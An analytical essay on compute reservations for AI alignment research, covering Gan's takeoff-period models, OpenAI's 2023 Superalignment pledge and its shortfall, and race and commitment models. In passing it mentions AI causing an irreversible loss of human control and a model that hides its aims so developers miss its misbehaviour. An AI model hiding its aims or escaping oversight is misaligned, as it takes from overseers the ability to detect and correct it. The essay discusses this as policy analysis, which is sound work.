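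Basing the trigger on researchers' productivity instead would raise a different problem, because nobody knows how much overall progress speeds up when researchers become more productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a gain of about 40 times and disputes it, guessing that about five times would be enough. Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model later told METR that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which would meet a fivefold trigger but not a fortyfold one.

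Capability measures can at least show when alignment research urgently needs more compute, and Hobbhahn's scaling condition shows how much it can use. A developer could use both. It would give alignment research a standing share of around 5 percent of its compute, enough to run the tests, and move more chips out of capability research when its models reached a capability milestone. Those chips would go to alignment research as its results justified them, and could serve customers until then.

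## Who should give up the compute, and when should it be spent?

A developer that wants more compute for safety research can take it from capability research, which delays its next models, or from customers, which leaves capability research at full speed. Gan's 18-month scenario comes from a model that compares these two sources by how much each reduces the risk of catastrophe and how much customers lose. The model is also relevant to whether the developer should use the compute early or hold it until AI systems are better at alignment research.

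### How the model works

The model covers the crunch period described earlier, which Gan calls the takeoff period and which lasts 18 months at full speed. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. As before, x, s and i are the shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed they stay at 50, 5 and 45 percent, while total compute, K, doubles every six months. Capability grows at the rate

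dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^(1/2),

where φ(F) is the productivity of capability research. It rises tenfold over the period, because better models do research faster. The square root means that halving x slows research to about 71 percent of its former pace, not to 50 percent. Compute also keeps growing in the meantime, so a developer that halves capability research from the start finishes at month 22.1 instead of month 18, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

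Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s), with y(s) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (s/s₀)^(1/2),

where s₀ is the usual 5 percent share and σ is the knowledge that a month of research at that share produces. Half of this learning needs no compute of its own, for example what a developer learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore raises learning by only about a fifth, and giving safety research all the compute would raise it 2.7 times.

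These returns are much lower than in the harmonic-mean example, where the fully automated team doubled its output whenever it doubled its compute. They may still be realistic if people have to review the results, because the number of reviewers does not grow with compute. Gan chose the curve as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one.

Knowledge lowers the hazard, which is the monthly rate at which catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard is

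λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, and it adds up for as long as the developer stays at that level. The second, k(F), is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and its total is the same whether the developer takes the steps quickly or slowly. Taking them slowly therefore increases exposure to the first danger and doesn't directly reduce the second. It helps only by giving safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives. With Gan's σ of 0.086, a month of safety research at the usual share reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

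The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. Gan sets h and k so that this probability is 75 percent at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range, which a developer at full speed crosses in the last three months.

Gan values customers' service at the square root of the compute they get times the quality of the models, so each further chip taken from customers reduces that value by more than the last. In the main comparisons, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US developers stopped.

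### Taking the compute from customers

If the developer keeps capability research at 50 percent and takes compute only from customers, it can raise safety research to 14.8 percent for the whole period without exceeding the limit, leaving customers with 35.2 percent. Nearly tripling the safety share in this way would make learning 36 percent faster and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent, without delaying any capability.

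The same loss to customers achieves more if the developer spends the safety compute early.

| Share for safety research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout (full speed) | 75 percent |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 58 percent |
| 25.8 percent for about 12 months, then 5 percent | 52 percent |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5 percent by about month 15 | 51 percent |

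Many people would put the full-speed risk well below 75 percent, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The plan in the last row cuts a full-speed risk of 25 percent to 14 percent, and one of 10 percent to about 5 percent. The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research stays the same at these lower risks.

The third row would be awkward to carry out. A developer that started with 1.1 million chips would give safety research 284,000 of them on the first day and about 1.1 million after a year, because its total would have quadrupled. It would then cut safety research to 220,000 chips, just before the most dangerous models arrived. In the model, this cut does no harm because the knowledge already gained does not fade. But some safety work, such as monitoring, has to happen while the dangerous models are running, and accumulated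 knowledge can't replace it.

### Customers or capability research?

Taking compute from capability research reduces hazard more than taking it from customers, because it delays the end of the period and knowledge grows in the meantime. Starting from the 14.8 percent plan, each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end by 0.11 months and cuts hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

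It can also hurt customers more, even though they keep their share of the chips, because they wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for more compute, since capability research no longer needs its half of the chips once the period ends. If customers can use all of those chips, their share rises to 95 percent, and they lose a lot with each month of delay. If they can use none of them, perhaps because the developer built the capacity for training and it works poorly for serving customers, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose much less.

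Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research by the hazard each removes per unit of lost service. Taking it from capability research removes 0.062 if customers can use everything this frees at the end, and 0.111 if they can use nothing. Taking it from customers removes 0.084 in either case. Customers are therefore the better source in the first case and capability research in the second. The two are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5 percent of the compute, the funding threshold. Below that, the developer should slow capability research as well.

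For a small sacrifice, the choice of source matters less than the timing. Even when customers can use none of the freed chips, cutting capability research as well as customer compute improves the best plan in the table by less than one percentage point. The source matters more when customers can lose more service. Once the limit on lost service passes about 30 percent, customers have so little compute left that taking the next chip from capability research is a smaller sacrifice, whether or not customers can use the freed chips. At a limit of 69 percent, the best plan that uses both sources reduces the probability of catastrophe to 21 percent, compared with 30 percent for the best plan that takes compute only from customers.

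The threshold also depends on capability research's starting share of compute. A developer that already gives this research most of its chips loses less time by taking one percentage point away. At the 11.5 percent limit, taking compute from capability research sets the developer back less in either case once that starting share passes 64 percent. At Anthropic, at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this figure that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research, not from customers who already want more than they can get.

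The figure is less decisive than that because it includes free users. The press estimate that excludes them is 66 percent. Subtracting the roughly 4 percent that may have gone to safety research leaves 62 percent, just below the 64 percent at which the answer changes, and some of that is the company's own everyday use of its models. But the 66 percent is a minimum, so the true share for capability research could be above or below 64 percent.

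Two other assumptions can reverse the answer. The first is how strongly research speeds up with compute. Gan assumes that 1 percent more compute makes capability research about 0.5 percent faster. If the figure is below 0.31 percent, taking the compute from capability research sacrifices less in either case, and if it is above 0.85 percent, taking it from customers does. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 0.67 percent lies between these thresholds, so it doesn't settle the question. The second assumption is how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers. If service is worth the fourth root of quality times compute instead of the square root, taking the compute from capability research always sacrifices less. If the power is three quarters, taking it from customers always does. Short-run estimates of how buyers respond to the price of AI tokens suggest that the value falls off quickly,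 which favours taking the compute from capability research. These estimates may not hold over a longer period, once customers have had time to find new uses.

All of this depends on safety research working reasonably well. If it were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would mainly add months spent with dangerous models, and taking a percentage point of compute from customers would reduce hazard more than taking it from capability research.

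### Spend it early or wait for better researchers?

The best plans in Gan's baseline spend most of the reserved compute in the first year, even though there seems to be a reason to save it for later AI systems. The argument for a reservation depends on those systems being able to do more alignment research than today's can.

Knowledge from safety research can reduce only the hazard still to come, so it helps more the earlier it is gained. Early research also takes less from customers, because the same share of compute later in the period contains more chips and each chip runs a better model.

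Waiting can still be right if safety research becomes more productive fast enough. The best ratio of safety compute to customer compute rises over time only while

growth rate of σ > λ/A + G/2 − r + (μ/2) × dF/dt.

Here A is the hazard still ahead, G is the growth rate of compute, r is the discount rate on future services, and μ is how much service improves as capability rises. The terms in G and r alone require σ to grow by more than 5.5 percent a month. If σ rises steadily with capability, the condition can hold only if σ also grows by a factor of at least √10 (about 3.16) over the period. Gan tests a threefold rise, which is slightly too small for the condition to hold at any date.

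Both figures are minimums. For the ratio to be higher at month 15 than at the start, σ would have to rise about 5.5-fold. This rough estimate combines all the terms over those 15 months, using Gan's full-speed numbers. Growth in compute contributes a factor of 2.4, better service a factor of 1.8, and the hazard already past a factor of 1.3, while discounting reduces the total by about 4 percent.

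Such a rise is conceivable. In the same model, better AI makes capability research ten times as productive, but the baseline keeps σ constant, so AI doesn't help safety research at all. That is close to the opposite of what people who favour automated alignment research hope for. If σ also rose tenfold, it would have risen 3.2-fold by month 15, halfway up the capability scale. That is still short of 5.5, so early spending would remain the better choice.

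But that conclusion relies on a less visible assumption, that learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the number of chips. Under that assumption, safety research with a 5 percent share learns no faster at month 18 than at the start, although it has eight times as many chips. This might be reasonable for human researchers who need few chips, but it is much less reasonable for automated researchers, since more chips can run more of them. Gan also considers a version in which the part of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of the number of chips. The factor of 2.4 then drops out, and σ has to rise only about 2.3-fold by month 15, so a tenfold rise over the whole period would be more than enough. By the same rough calculation, the best ratio of safety to customer compute would nearly double by month 15 and then fall as the remaining hazard ran out.

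The case for early spending is therefore weakest when AI systems do the research and get better at it with each generation, which are also the conditions that make a compute reservation attractive. We do not know whether σ will rise that fast. The 2026 experiments suggest that it may differ between kinds of research. Agents can already repair failures that benchmarks measure, so there is little reason to delay that work. They handled open-ended questions badly, and a developer might get far more from the same chips by saving those questions for later models.

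### What a year's pause shows about timing

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests the timing with a 12-month pause. During the pause, the developer stops capability research and gives its compute to safety research, then continues along its original path. The risk without a pause is again 75 percent. The four cases differ in how productive safety research becomes and how much of the early knowledge still applies to the strongest models.

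| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

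Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last case, where later research is more productive and much of the early knowledge has stopped being useful. Even there, starting at once leaves a developer only three points worse off. Waiting too long is more dangerous than starting at once. In the baseline, the benefit of each month of pause shrinks over the period, and after month 16.7 a further month does more harm than good. By then the current model is very dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

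The most extreme early plan in the same paper gives all compute to safety research for a year. Total compute quadruples during that year, so the developer can then repeat its original capability research with 12.5 percent of its chips instead of 50 percent. Safety research gets the rest. The plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in the baseline. But customers would get nothing for 30 months, which no company that depends on sales could accept.

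The model takes its dates and risks from the AI Futures Project's estimates, but the group nevertheless prefers to gain time late in the takeoff. Part of the disagreement is about σ, which the group evidently expects to rise as AI systems get smarter.

Another part is about what a developer can do with a dangerous model. In Gan's calculations, the AI already in use remains hazardous after capability research stops. By the end of the full-speed period, the combined hazard from this AI and from further progress is so high that a month at the same rate would mean about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project wants a developer that catches its model misbehaving to stop using it until the developer has good safeguards. If developers can do this in time, a late pause is much safer than Gan's calculations suggest. But if a model hides its aims, they may not know that they need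 to stop using it.

Gan's model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, so spending "early" means spending as soon as agents that capable exist, which may be some years away. The result does not support waiting past that point for a more impressive milestone, but it also does not cover spending today. The model also sets no limit on how fast a safety team can put compute to use. A developer without enough reviewers for the output of 284,000 chips on the first day would have to build up more slowly, even if the model favors spending faster.

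### Committing before anyone knows how well safety research works

The terms of a compute reservation have to be set before anyone knows how productive automated safety research will be. Gan tests how much this uncertainty matters, using 13 sets of assumptions about safety research. They differ in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from growth in total compute, and whether danger continues after the period ends. In three of them, safety work also advances capability, by as much as if a fifth of the safety compute had gone to capability research.

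The regulator has to choose one fixed set of shares without knowing which version is true. Gan measures each choice by its regret, which is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than the lowest that a regulator who knew the truth could have reached with fixed shares. The regulator chooses the shares with the smallest worst-case regret.

In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, the regulator loses almost nothing by not knowing how productive safety research is. At the 11.5 percent limit, regret is never more than 0.15 percentage points. The productivity of safety research does not affect how much customers lose under a given set of shares or when each capability arrives, so the regulator knows in advance which plans stay within the limit. The ranking of those plans also barely changes. If customers can use all the compute that becomes free at the end,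 a safety share of 14.5 percent is the best choice in all ten versions.

When safety work does advance capability, regret reaches 5.9 points. Better models then reach customers sooner, so customers lose less under the plan than the regulator expected, and a regulator who had known this would have reserved more compute for safety research. This is perhaps surprising, since people usually cite capability spillover as an argument against large safety quotas. Knowing in advance whether there is spillover would eliminate the regret, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

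A plan can have low regret and still leave a very high risk of catastrophe. If safety research is half as productive as in the baseline, the chosen plan reduces the probability of catastrophe only from 94 to 88 percent, and if it is a quarter as productive, from 98 to 97 percent. The regulator's regret is still low because no other feasible plan does much better. This is a reason to promise compute rather than a level of safety. In the companion paper, Gan examines a promise to keep the hazard below about 5 percent a month without delaying any capability by more than a year. No plan achieves this if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as in the baseline.

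The 13 versions also test only shares that stay constant for the whole period, so they provide evidence about how much compute to reserve but little about when to spend it, which depends on how σ changes. A developer could therefore fix the size of its reservation in advance and leave some of the schedule open. It could start with a large share at the trigger and hold back part of the total, to release if later models are much better at alignment research. This would require a trusted measure of safety productivity, and it would give the developer's leaders a reason to keep postponing the use of the compute they held back.

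### What the numbers rest on

The probabilities come from judgments, not data. Both σ and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which good regulation based on assessed risk reduces the 75 percent to about 40. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the period and solves for the σ that gives the same result. The model is therefore not evidence that safety research works, because the effectiveness of that research is one of the inputs. The comparisons between plans are more robust than the levels of risk. When Gan varies how the hazard arises and how much the pause reduces it, the funding threshold stays between 61.8 and 65.3 percent.

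The model also measures customers' losses in service rather than money, so it can't show how much revenue the developer would lose to a reservation. And it includes only one developer, which carries out the regulator's plan and has no interests of its own. A real developer earns money from customers and gains from being first, so it may refuse a plan that would make everyone safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competitors, each of which gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

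## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20 percent?

The developer in Gan's model carries out whatever plan the regulator chooses. OpenAI's pledge of July 2023 is the only large public case of a real developer promising compute for automated alignment research. Within a year, the company had disbanded the team at the centre of the plan. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI also broke its promise, because the wording could be read in several ways and most of the evidence about the amounts of compute comes from anonymous sources.

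### What the company wrote

OpenAI made the pledge twice in its announcement, in slightly different words. In the opening paragraph, it introduces a new team under Sutskever and Leike and dedicates 20% of the compute secured so far "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team's work. Later, it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on aligning superintelligence. There it calls the Superalignment team its main bet in basic research and adds that it expects many teams to contribute.

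In an interview on AXRP that summer, Leike said the number had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but not so large that people would doubt it could still train frontier models. The 20 percent was therefore a signal rather than an estimate of how much compute the research required. Leike said that nobody really knew how much that would be, and that the team might need much less or have to ask for more. He defined "secured" compute as everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had ordered. Asked whether OpenAI would keep setting aside 20 percent as it acquired more chips, he said it depended on how things went.

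On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin told Leike that a listener worried the promised compute would look small once OpenAI had grown. Leike answered that people should compare the promise with the company's earlier investment in alignment, not with capability research, and that it would much more than triple that earlier investment. He also said the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team", since another team might take a method his team had developed and run it at scale. He was fairly confident that his team would get even more compute if it had a good plan for using it.

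### Ten months of requests

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing half a dozen sources, that the Superalignment team's compute never came close to 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The sources told Fortune that the team's compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity for new projects between budget meetings, but the sources said senior executives routinely refused the team's requests.

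One source said nobody ever gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Wen and colleagues later gave AI agents a similar problem. But the source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

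Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work at the company. The sources said that without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough influence to get it compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams.

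Only part of this is on the record. After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". His statement confirms a shortage but gives no amount. The refusals, the missing schedule and the claim that the share never approached 20 percent all come from unnamed people. They had good reason to stay anonymous, since they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Some may also have resented losing an internal dispute. But they agreed about the amount and disagreed about when the trouble began, so they do not seem to have coordinated their accounts.

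OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. Kahn reports that they thanked him and described an approach to safety that emphasized testing models in development much more than theory about how to make future, more powerful models safe. That was a marked change from the purpose of the 2023 pledge.

Two years later, in April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) says it drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff. According to Tech Brew, the investigation found that the Superalignment team received only about 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not give the source of the figure or say when OpenAI's total was measured. The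 figure agrees with what Fortune's sources said, but it may come from some of the same people, so it should not count as fully independent confirmation.

The detail about old hardware also matters, because a team with slow chips can do less than its share of chips or electricity suggests. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company trains frontier models on premium hardware and uses cheaper infrastructure for high-volume work. The 2023 pledge did not specify which kind of hardware alignment research would get.

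### The answer to the senators

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman and asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They cited the 2023 announcement but left out "secured to date", so the question seemed to be about all of OpenAI's compute, and they replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, a much broader category. If the answer was yes, they asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

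Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years. The 20 percent was still a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman made the same point on X at the time.

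OpenAI was partly right that the compute was not promised to Leike's team alone. The 2023 announcement expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told Wiblin before any dispute arose that the compute was not necessarily for his team. OpenAI therefore did not invent this reading afterwards, as some people have accused it of doing.

The change of purpose is harder to defend. The announcement had kept the new team's work separate from OpenAI's existing safety work. Leike told AXRP in 2023 that probably more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, worked on aligning the company's existing models, compared with about 20 on his own team. If the pledge covered all safety work, OpenAI could count compute it would have used anyway to make ChatGPT a better product, and might have met the target without giving any extra compute to the problem it had promised to solve.

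The term "safety" can be applied even more broadly. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### How small a fifth could become

Even on a strict reading of its purpose, the pledge could require very little because OpenAI grew so fast. Friar puts the company's compute, measured by the electrical power it draws, at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the 2023 and 2024 figures as year-end values.

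Suppose that the promised base was 0.2 gigawatts. A fifth of it is 0.04 gigawatts, which was 20 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, 6.7 percent a year later and 2.1 percent at the end of 2025. In general, if total compute grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed amount that starts at 20 percent makes up

share after t years = 0.20 / g^t

of the total. Power also understates the growth, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year, and at that rate the 20 percent would fall to 1.25 percent after two years.

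The schedule also matters. The table applies the readings that Kahn's source described, and the one many people took from the headlines, to a company whose compute triples every year for four years. Figures are percentages of the company's total compute.

| Reading of the pledge | Start of year 1 | Start of year 2 | Start of year 3 | Start of year 4 | All four years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
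| 20 percent of all compute as it grows | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 percent of the 2023 base, every year | 20 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 percent of the 2023 base, every year | 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 percent of the 2023 base for three years, then 17 percent | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The last column compares the compute promised over four years with all the compute the company would have in that time. With capacity tripling every year, the total is (3^4 − 1)/ln 3, or about 73 times what the original chips could provide in one year. A fifth of those chips running for all four years would provide 0.8 times as much as all of them provide in one year, and 0.8/73 is 1.1 percent. OpenAI's sentence could therefore have meant anything from 20 percent of its compute to about 0.3 percent.

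The base of 0.2 gigawatts is a stand-in and could be too high or too low. It is a figure for the end of 2023, and OpenAI was probably running less than that in July. But Leike's definition also included chips on order, and OpenAI has not published how many it had ordered. If the orders already covered everything it was running by the end of 2024, the base would have been 0.6 gigawatts, and a fifth of that was still 6.3 percent of the company's compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI could hardly have handed over that much immediately, because a fifth of 0.6 gigawatts was more than half of what it was running at the end of 2023.

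These readings also affect how to judge the reported 1 to 2 percent. Suppose it was a share of the compute OpenAI was running during the team's ten months, and that this compute was tripling every year. Average compute over those months would be about 1.6 times the July 2023 level, so the team would have received between 1.6 and 3.3 percent of the original base. That is far below 20 percent, and below the 5 percent a year that would come from spreading the 20 percent evenly over four years. But it would be enough under a schedule that left most of the compute until the fourth year.

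There was a reasonable argument for such a schedule, since a plan to run large numbers of automated researchers needs most of its compute after they are built. Leike told AXRP that OpenAI had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not very useful, and that he hoped to have mostly finished building the automated researcher after about three years. He also told Wiblin that none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale yet.

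This argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had told the team that the compute would come late, or had kept the team together to use it. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI did neither, and it refused the smaller amounts that the team requested in the meantime for early experiments. Those experiments were supposed to show how to align the automated researcher before OpenAI ran it at scale.

The four years end in July 2027, so strictly speaking, OpenAI had not missed a deadline when it disbanded the team. It could also still deliver the compute using a small share of its capacity. If the base was 0.2 gigawatts and the promise was 20 percent of one year's compute, spread over the four years, OpenAI could deliver the whole amount in about eight days with the 1.9 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025. If the promise was 20 percent in every year, it would take about a month.

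### The terms that were missing

OpenAI's announcement left five terms open, and each gave the company room to claim that it was keeping its word.

| Term | What the 2023 announcement specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date" | The amount, the kind of chips, and whether orders counted |
| Schedule | Four years | How much to provide in each year |
| Recipient | Work on superintelligence alignment by many teams | The Superalignment team's share, and which other projects qualified |
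| Reporting | Nothing about compute | Who would measure the allocation and publish it |
| Consequence of breach | Nothing | Who could object, and what they could demand |

More precise wording on the base, schedule and recipient would have settled most of the disagreement about what OpenAI owed, but it would not have shown how much compute the company actually provided. Leike said on AXRP that OpenAI would have to tell the public if it failed to solve the problem in four years. That made OpenAI accountable only for the result of the research, which outsiders could not judge until the end. They could have checked the compute every quarter if OpenAI had reported it. Without such reports, the public learned about the shortage from resignations and leaks.

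The lack of any penalty for breaking the promise mattered at least as much. Leike told Wiblin that "nobody forced them to" make the commitment, which he took as a sign that the company was serious. But because the commitment was voluntary, nobody could make OpenAI keep it. The team's claim to compute seems to have depended heavily on Sutskever's standing, and it weakened when he lost that standing in a dispute over who should run OpenAI. The team could ask for chips, and its leaders could resign in protest, but it had no enforceable right to the compute.

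## Would a developer keep the promise when rivals are close?

OpenAI's 2023 pledge ran into trouble well before any crunch period. A developer might break even a later promise with clearer terms and sincere leaders behind it, because the reasons for making a promise and the reasons for keeping it apply at different times.

### A plan that stops being best

Governments face this problem too. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government's best plan today may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. The Nobel committee, in its background paper for the pair's 2004 prize, describes this as a fundamental problem for many policy decisions, such as setting tax rates.

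Suppose a government promises low taxes to companies that build factories. Once the factories are built, their owners can't easily move them, so a higher tax raises money without driving the investment away. If the government works out its best policy again at that point, it will raise the tax, even if nobody's goals have changed. Companies that expect this won't build the factories. Kydland and Prescott explain in a later paper on taxation that a planner who solves the problem again, taking past decisions as given, arrives at a different plan from the original.

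A promise of compute has the same structure. The developer gets much of the benefit early, when safety researchers join the company and regulators decide to hold off. It gives up the compute later, in the crunch period, when it already has those benefits.

### What a breach would have to cost

Suppose the developer that wins the race gets a prize worth 100. One competitor has reserved compute for alignment research and is considering diverting it to capability research. In calm times, this would raise its chance of winning by 3 percentage points. In a crunch, it would raise the chance by 10 points. Either way, the developer loses safety research that it values at 1. Diverting the compute pays if

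Δp × 100 − 1 > C,

where Δp is the increase in the chance of winning and C is the cost of breaking the promise, for example in fines, resignations or lost trust.

| | Calm times | Crunch period |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the better chance of winning | 3 | 10 |
| Value of the lost safety research to the developer | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest cost of a breach that removes the gain | 2 | 9 |

The developer will therefore keep its promise only if it would lose at least 2 by breaking it in calm times and at least 9 in a crunch. If it would lose 5 in either case, it will keep the promise for years and then break it in a crunch, when the promise was meant to apply. Its good record in calm times would be little guide to what it would do in a crunch.

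The example becomes a case of time inconsistency once we include the benefit the developer gets before the crunch. Suppose everyone expects a crunch, and the developer gains 12 in advance if people believe its promise. If it makes the promise and keeps it, it gains 12 and gives up 9, so it ends up 3 better off than if it had promised nothing. But when the crunch comes, it already has the 12, and diverting the compute would add another 9. Researchers and regulators who can work this out won't believe the promise, so the developer never gets the 12. It would do better if it could ensure that breaking the promise would leave it worse off than keeping it, which is the purpose of a commitment device.

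The 3 and 10 points are invented, but Gan's model of competing developers gives some idea of their size. In that model, three developers race through the 18-month crunch period, and each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Suppose one developer has half its compute in capability research and a quarter in reserve, and moves the whole reserve to capability research on the first day. By Gan's formulas, it would finish about 2.2 months early, and its chance of winning would rise from 33 to 37 percent. A rise of 10 points would require a contest about 2.6 times as sensitive to head starts. In such a contest, a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win 84 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent in Gan's baseline. The crunch figure therefore fits a market in which finishing first nearly determines who leads.

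### How much safety a lead allows

The example does not account for the developer's rivals. Race models include them, and in these models a developer's safety effort depends on how close its rivals are.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Safety therefore slows a team down, as giving compute to alignment research would. The model also includes enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

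If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the winner's level of safety is

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e = 1, a team that leads by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, it chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. With any more safety than that, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. Enmity matters as much as the lead does, since halving e doubles the safety that a given lead allows.

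Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, bring compute into a similar contest. Developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance, p, grows with the compute spent on it, raised to the power β. The odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ),

where A is a constant, X is the compute for safety, α is how strongly safety responds to that compute, and θ is how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

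A developer could therefore keep a promise to reserve a fixed share of its compute for safety and still become less safe as it grows. Suppose α = β = 0.5 and, for illustration, θ = 1.5. If the developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance, the safety share stays constant, but its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16 percent. To keep the odds the same while doubling its performance compute, it would have to multiply its safety compute by about 2.8. If θ were below 1, a constant share would make the developer safer as it grew. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models.

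Jensen and colleagues also find that one developer with a large enough cost advantage can both win and be safe, so the risk of disaster falls towards zero. A small advantage can raise that risk, because the developer still has a rival to beat and puts much of the extra compute into performance. In both models, a developer has the most room for safety when it is far ahead, which by definition it is not in a crunch period.

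### Restraint that depends on the other side

The teams in these two models choose their safety once and cannot respond to one another, whereas real developers watch their rivals and can change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. A safety threshold advances at speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and a disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is beyond the threshold. A firm is racing when it goes at top speed and pacing when it stays level with the threshold.

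A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard beyond the threshold is constant, it determines what the firms can sustain.

| Hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

The lower limit comes from comparing racing together with pacing together. When both firms race, each loses part of its gain to the other's progress, so its profit grows by only α − β for each unit of capability. The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival races regardless. If that firm slows down alone, it gives up growth at the full rate α, so slowing down is worthwhile only at a higher hazard. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will pace only if it expects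 the other to do so.

This is the most hopeful result for a promise without outside penalties, because in the middle range a rival's response can be enough to deter a developer from breaking it. Some leaders describe being in roughly this position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two of them from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all competitors would pause too, said "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which both sides slow down.

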